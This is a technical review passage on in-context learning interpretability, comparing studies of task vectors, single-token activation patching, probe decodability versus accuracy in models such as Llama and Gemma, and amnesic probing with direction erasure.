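In 2023, Hendel and colleagues patched a single activation at the final token of a prompt without demonstrations, and the model performed the task. The title of Cheng and Zhang's paper, *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, seems to contradict this earlier result. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* reports the same effect as Hendel and colleagues in Llama-13B. Average accuracy over five groups of tasks was 10.3% without demonstrations, and adding a task vector from a prompt with ten demonstrations raised it to 72.3%.

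Task vectors work less well when a task combines two opposite rules. In Llama-7B, a task vector for changing lowercase letters to capitals scored 91%, and one for the reverse scored 99%. When the demonstrations mixed both directions, so that "a" became "A" and "B" became "b", the model scored 100% with the full prompt but only 55% with the task vector. With the task vector, it usually gave the right letter but couldn't reliably choose the case.

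The paper's explanation is that a task vector acts like a single demonstration formed by adding weighted demonstrations together. In a simplified transformer with linear attention, a single demonstration lets the model learn only a rank-one map $W = uv^\top$, whose outputs are all multiples of one vector $u$. If such a map sends $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$, both must be multiples of $u$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Then

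$$x = Wy = cWx = cy = c^2x,$$

which means that $c = \pm 1$. The map can copy an input or reverse its sign, but can't swap two arbitrary vectors. The theory fits two exceptions in the experiments, copying letters (98%) and giving antonyms (73%), if antonyms are roughly opposite vectors. Whether large language models have the same limitation for the same reason is less certain.

Li and colleagues tested which tokens hold a working task vector. Using prompts with eight demonstrations and a dummy query, they took activations from each of the five format tokens and patched them into the same token in a prompt without demonstrations. They searched for the best layer for each token, using 50 queries per task. Patching the colon before the answer restored performance on most tasks. Patching the "Q", the colon after it, the newline or the "A" restored almost nothing, although linear probes identified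 the task almost perfectly at all four.

The few exceptions were partly an artefact of the tasks. Patching the "Q" could make the model repeat the first word of the query, which is the correct answer when the task is to choose the first item. Researchers should therefore compare a successful patch with what the model would achieve by copying alone.

For twelve of the fourteen tasks in Gemma 3, adding demonstrations improved the task vectors at the colon before the answer at about the same rate as it improved ordinary answers. The exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list. Even with 32 demonstrations, task vectors for these two tasks recovered less than half of the model's accuracy with the full prompt. Li and colleagues suggest that counting may need intermediate results that a single activation can't restore.

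A task vector can also represent only the next part of a task. In some prompts, Li and colleagues asked for an antonym followed by the maker of a product. A vector from the colon before the answer restored the first part but not the second. Patching the comma before the second part with an activation from the matching comma restored that part 20% to 46% of the time, depending on the model, while using an activation from the colon almost never worked. A probe at the colon could therefore label the whole two-part task correctly even though patching in the activation from there would restore only the first part.

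Other tokens also hold some usable information. When Li and colleagues moved activations from the colon after "Q" to the colon before the answer, this partly restored some tasks. In Qwen3, working task vectors also had some effect when placed at tokens that don't normally hold them. An activation's effect therefore depends partly on the information it holds and partly on whether later components can use that information from the position where the researcher puts it.

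### Reconciling the two results

The choice of token probably explains most of the conflict. Cheng and Zhang never patched the final prompt token alone, which is where Hendel et al. and Li et al. found working task vectors. The model predicts its answer at that token, so a patch there affects the answer directly through the residual stream. A patch at a demonstration token affects the answer only if attention heads at later tokens read it.

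Another difference is that Cheng and Zhang's receiving prompts contained five competing demonstrations of a different task, while those of Li and colleagues contained none. Competition therefore can't explain why most of Li and colleagues' format tokens failed. It also didn't prevent the final token from working in another of Hendel and colleagues' experiments, where they wrote the task vector for one task into prompts that demonstrated another and the model mostly performed the vector's task. Competition is more likely to matter at the demonstration tokens, where a patch changes only one of several sources of evidence.

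Cheng and Zhang suggest that earlier methods succeeded because averaging over prompts captures information distributed across positions. This explanation is unconvincing because their own single-position patches were averages over ten prompts and still failed. Averaging activations at one position also can't add information that was only at other positions, and Hendel and colleagues' procedure works with a vector from a single prompt. Cheng and Zhang also predict that vectors from a single demonstration will fail, but Li and colleagues found that task vectors recovered a fairly stable share of the model's usual accuracy as the number of demonstrations changed.

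A small experiment on the list tasks could separate the effect of which token is patched from the effect of a competing task. The researcher would patch either the last output token or the final arrow, in prompts whose demonstrations either show another task or follow no rule. If patching the final arrow works in both kinds of prompt and patching the output token works only when no other task competes, both the choice of token and the competition matter. If patching the output token fails in both, its activation is not sufficient by itself, and competition can't explain the failure.

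The results are also consistent with successive steps in one process. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that 97% of the activity of task-detection features in Gemma-1 2B fell on output tokens, while task-execution features were active mostly on arrows. When they removed the directions for detecting each task and held the attention weights fixed, the corresponding execution features became much less active for most tasks, though the effect was weaker for naming people's professions and for turning verbs into "-ing" forms. The model therefore uses the information at the demonstrations, even though a single demonstration token may be dispensable.

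Kharlapenko and colleagues also found considerable redundancy, since they had to remove several hundred features to damage a task severely. These removals mostly left unrelated tasks intact, so the features were fairly specific to their tasks. However, removing features for one task also damaged similar tasks, such as translations into different languages.

### Does better decodability mean better performance?

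Han and colleagues provide evidence that the model uses the differences in its activations that make tasks separable. In their small regression transformer, they replaced an input's activations at layer 5 with the average for either its own group of inputs or a different group. By the end of training, using the average for the input's own group improved predictions, while using the average for any other group made them much worse.

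An earlier stage of training serves as a control. At that point, activations for one group had separated from the rest, but those for the other three groups still overlapped. Swapping average activations among those three groups did not raise the error, while swapping between them and the separate group raised it sharply. The increase therefore depended on whether the model distinguished the two groups, not on patching alone. The larger error doesn't show that the model performed the other task correctly, since a patch that only disrupted the model's computation could also raise it.

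In Llama-3.1-8B, Han and colleagues patched average activations into the token before the answer, at layer 15 for parts of speech and layer 13 for binary operations. On tasks whose activations separated well, such as nouns and AND, averages from the correct task improved accuracy by up to about 14%, and averages from the Null class lowered it by up to about 15%. For poorly separated tasks, such as prepositions and XOR, the changes were only about 2% and 6%. Part of this difference may arise because a task the model rarely performs correctly has little accuracy to lose.

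Decodability, which was higher for tasks that the model performed well, also rose together with accuracy during the pretraining of OLMo-7B. These correlations suggest that task inference limits performance, but longer training can improve many abilities at once. Stronger evidence comes from comparing different ways to change decodability. The table adds the results for naming the task to the earlier ones for fine-tuning:

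| Llama-3.1-8B | Decodability, parts of speech | Accuracy | Decodability, binary operations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four demonstrations | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| Task named in the prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |
| First ten layers fine-tuned | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Last ten layers fine-tuned | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |

When the prompt named the task, the probe could decode part-of-speech tasks almost perfectly, but the model still failed on about two thirds of the prompts. Fine-tuning the first ten layers gave slightly lower decodability and about twice the accuracy. Han and colleagues warn that the probe may have detected the words that name the task. Even if the model inferred the task from those words, it could still have failed to find the first adjective or preposition in the sentence.

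In the last row, by contrast, accuracy on binary operations rose by 40 points without any change in decodability. The model must have learned to use existing information better or to infer more in later layers. Decodability at one layer therefore does not guarantee good performance or limit it.

Fine-tuning the first ten layers raised both measures, which Han and colleagues take as evidence of a causal link. This result is weaker evidence than patching because training early layers can change more than the task representation. The model may also learn to process the sentences or binary numbers better, which would help it perform the task even if task identity were no easier to decode.

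### Erasing the probed direction

Patching a whole activation changes much more than the information a probe uses. Erasure is more selective. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing the property a probe can decode and then checking whether the model's predictions change. For two tasks, let $w$ be the difference between the probe's weights for one task and the other. Removing this direction gives

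$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

Because $w\cdot h' = 0$ for every prompt, the original probe can no longer distinguish the tasks. Another direction may still separate them, so the researcher trains a new probe on the altered activations, removes its direction too, and repeats this until held-out accuracy falls to chance. The forward pass then continues from $h'$. If the model performs the task as well as before, it did not depend on the linearly decodable information at that layer and position.

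If performance falls after erasure, the researcher has to check whether the loss is specific to the erased directions. Removing the same number of random directions shows how much damage any removal of that size would cause. As with ablation, erasing the directions at one token may miss the model's use of them, since the model may read the task from a copy at another token. For demonstration tokens, a researcher should therefore erase the directions at all output tokens and separators together, as well as one position at a time.

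Kumar, Tan and Sharma objected in 2022 that a probe can rely on features that merely correlate with the property. Erasing the probe's directions can then remove the wrong information and leave some of the right information behind. A simple example shows how. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $c$ for the task and $s$ for the form of the output, and both are either $1$ or $-1$. In the training prompts they always agree. A regularised probe gives them equal weight, so $w = (1, 1)$, and erasure produces

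$$h' = \left(\frac{c-s}{2},\ \frac{s-c}{2}\right).$$

After erasure, the activation is $(0, 0)$ for every training prompt. This removes both the task and the form of the output, so if the answers get worse, either loss could be the cause. In a new prompt with $c = 1$ and $s = -1$, erasure leaves the activation at $(1, -1)$, so the task remains fully readable. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the task, when the erasure had failed to remove it.

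This objection applies directly to Cheng and Zhang's eight tasks, where task identity and output form nearly always occur together. It is weaker for the list tasks, because their outputs have the same form and come from the same words. The probe could still rely on another feature correlated with the task, so a researcher should train it on one word pool and format and check the erasure on another.

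A related test patches only the part of an activation that the probe uses. If $P$ projects onto the probe's directions, the new activation is

$$h' = h + P\,(h^{\text{source}} - h).$$

Li and colleagues' results make this test especially worthwhile at the colon before the answer. As described earlier, probes trained on the other format tokens also worked at this colon, so the colon shares directions with tokens that do not hold working task vectors. They also compared the probe's directions with the twenty directions along which activations at the colon varied most. For the simpler tasks, 40% to 60% of the probe's directions lay within those twenty, compared with 10% to 25% for list operations.

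This overlap doesn't show which directions the model uses, because large variation between activations may not affect the answer. Patching only the probe's directions into a prompt without demonstrations would show whether they can restore the task. Patching everything except those directions would show whether the task vector works without them. If the second patch works and the first fails, the probe's directions reliably identify the task, but the model performs it using other information in the same activation.
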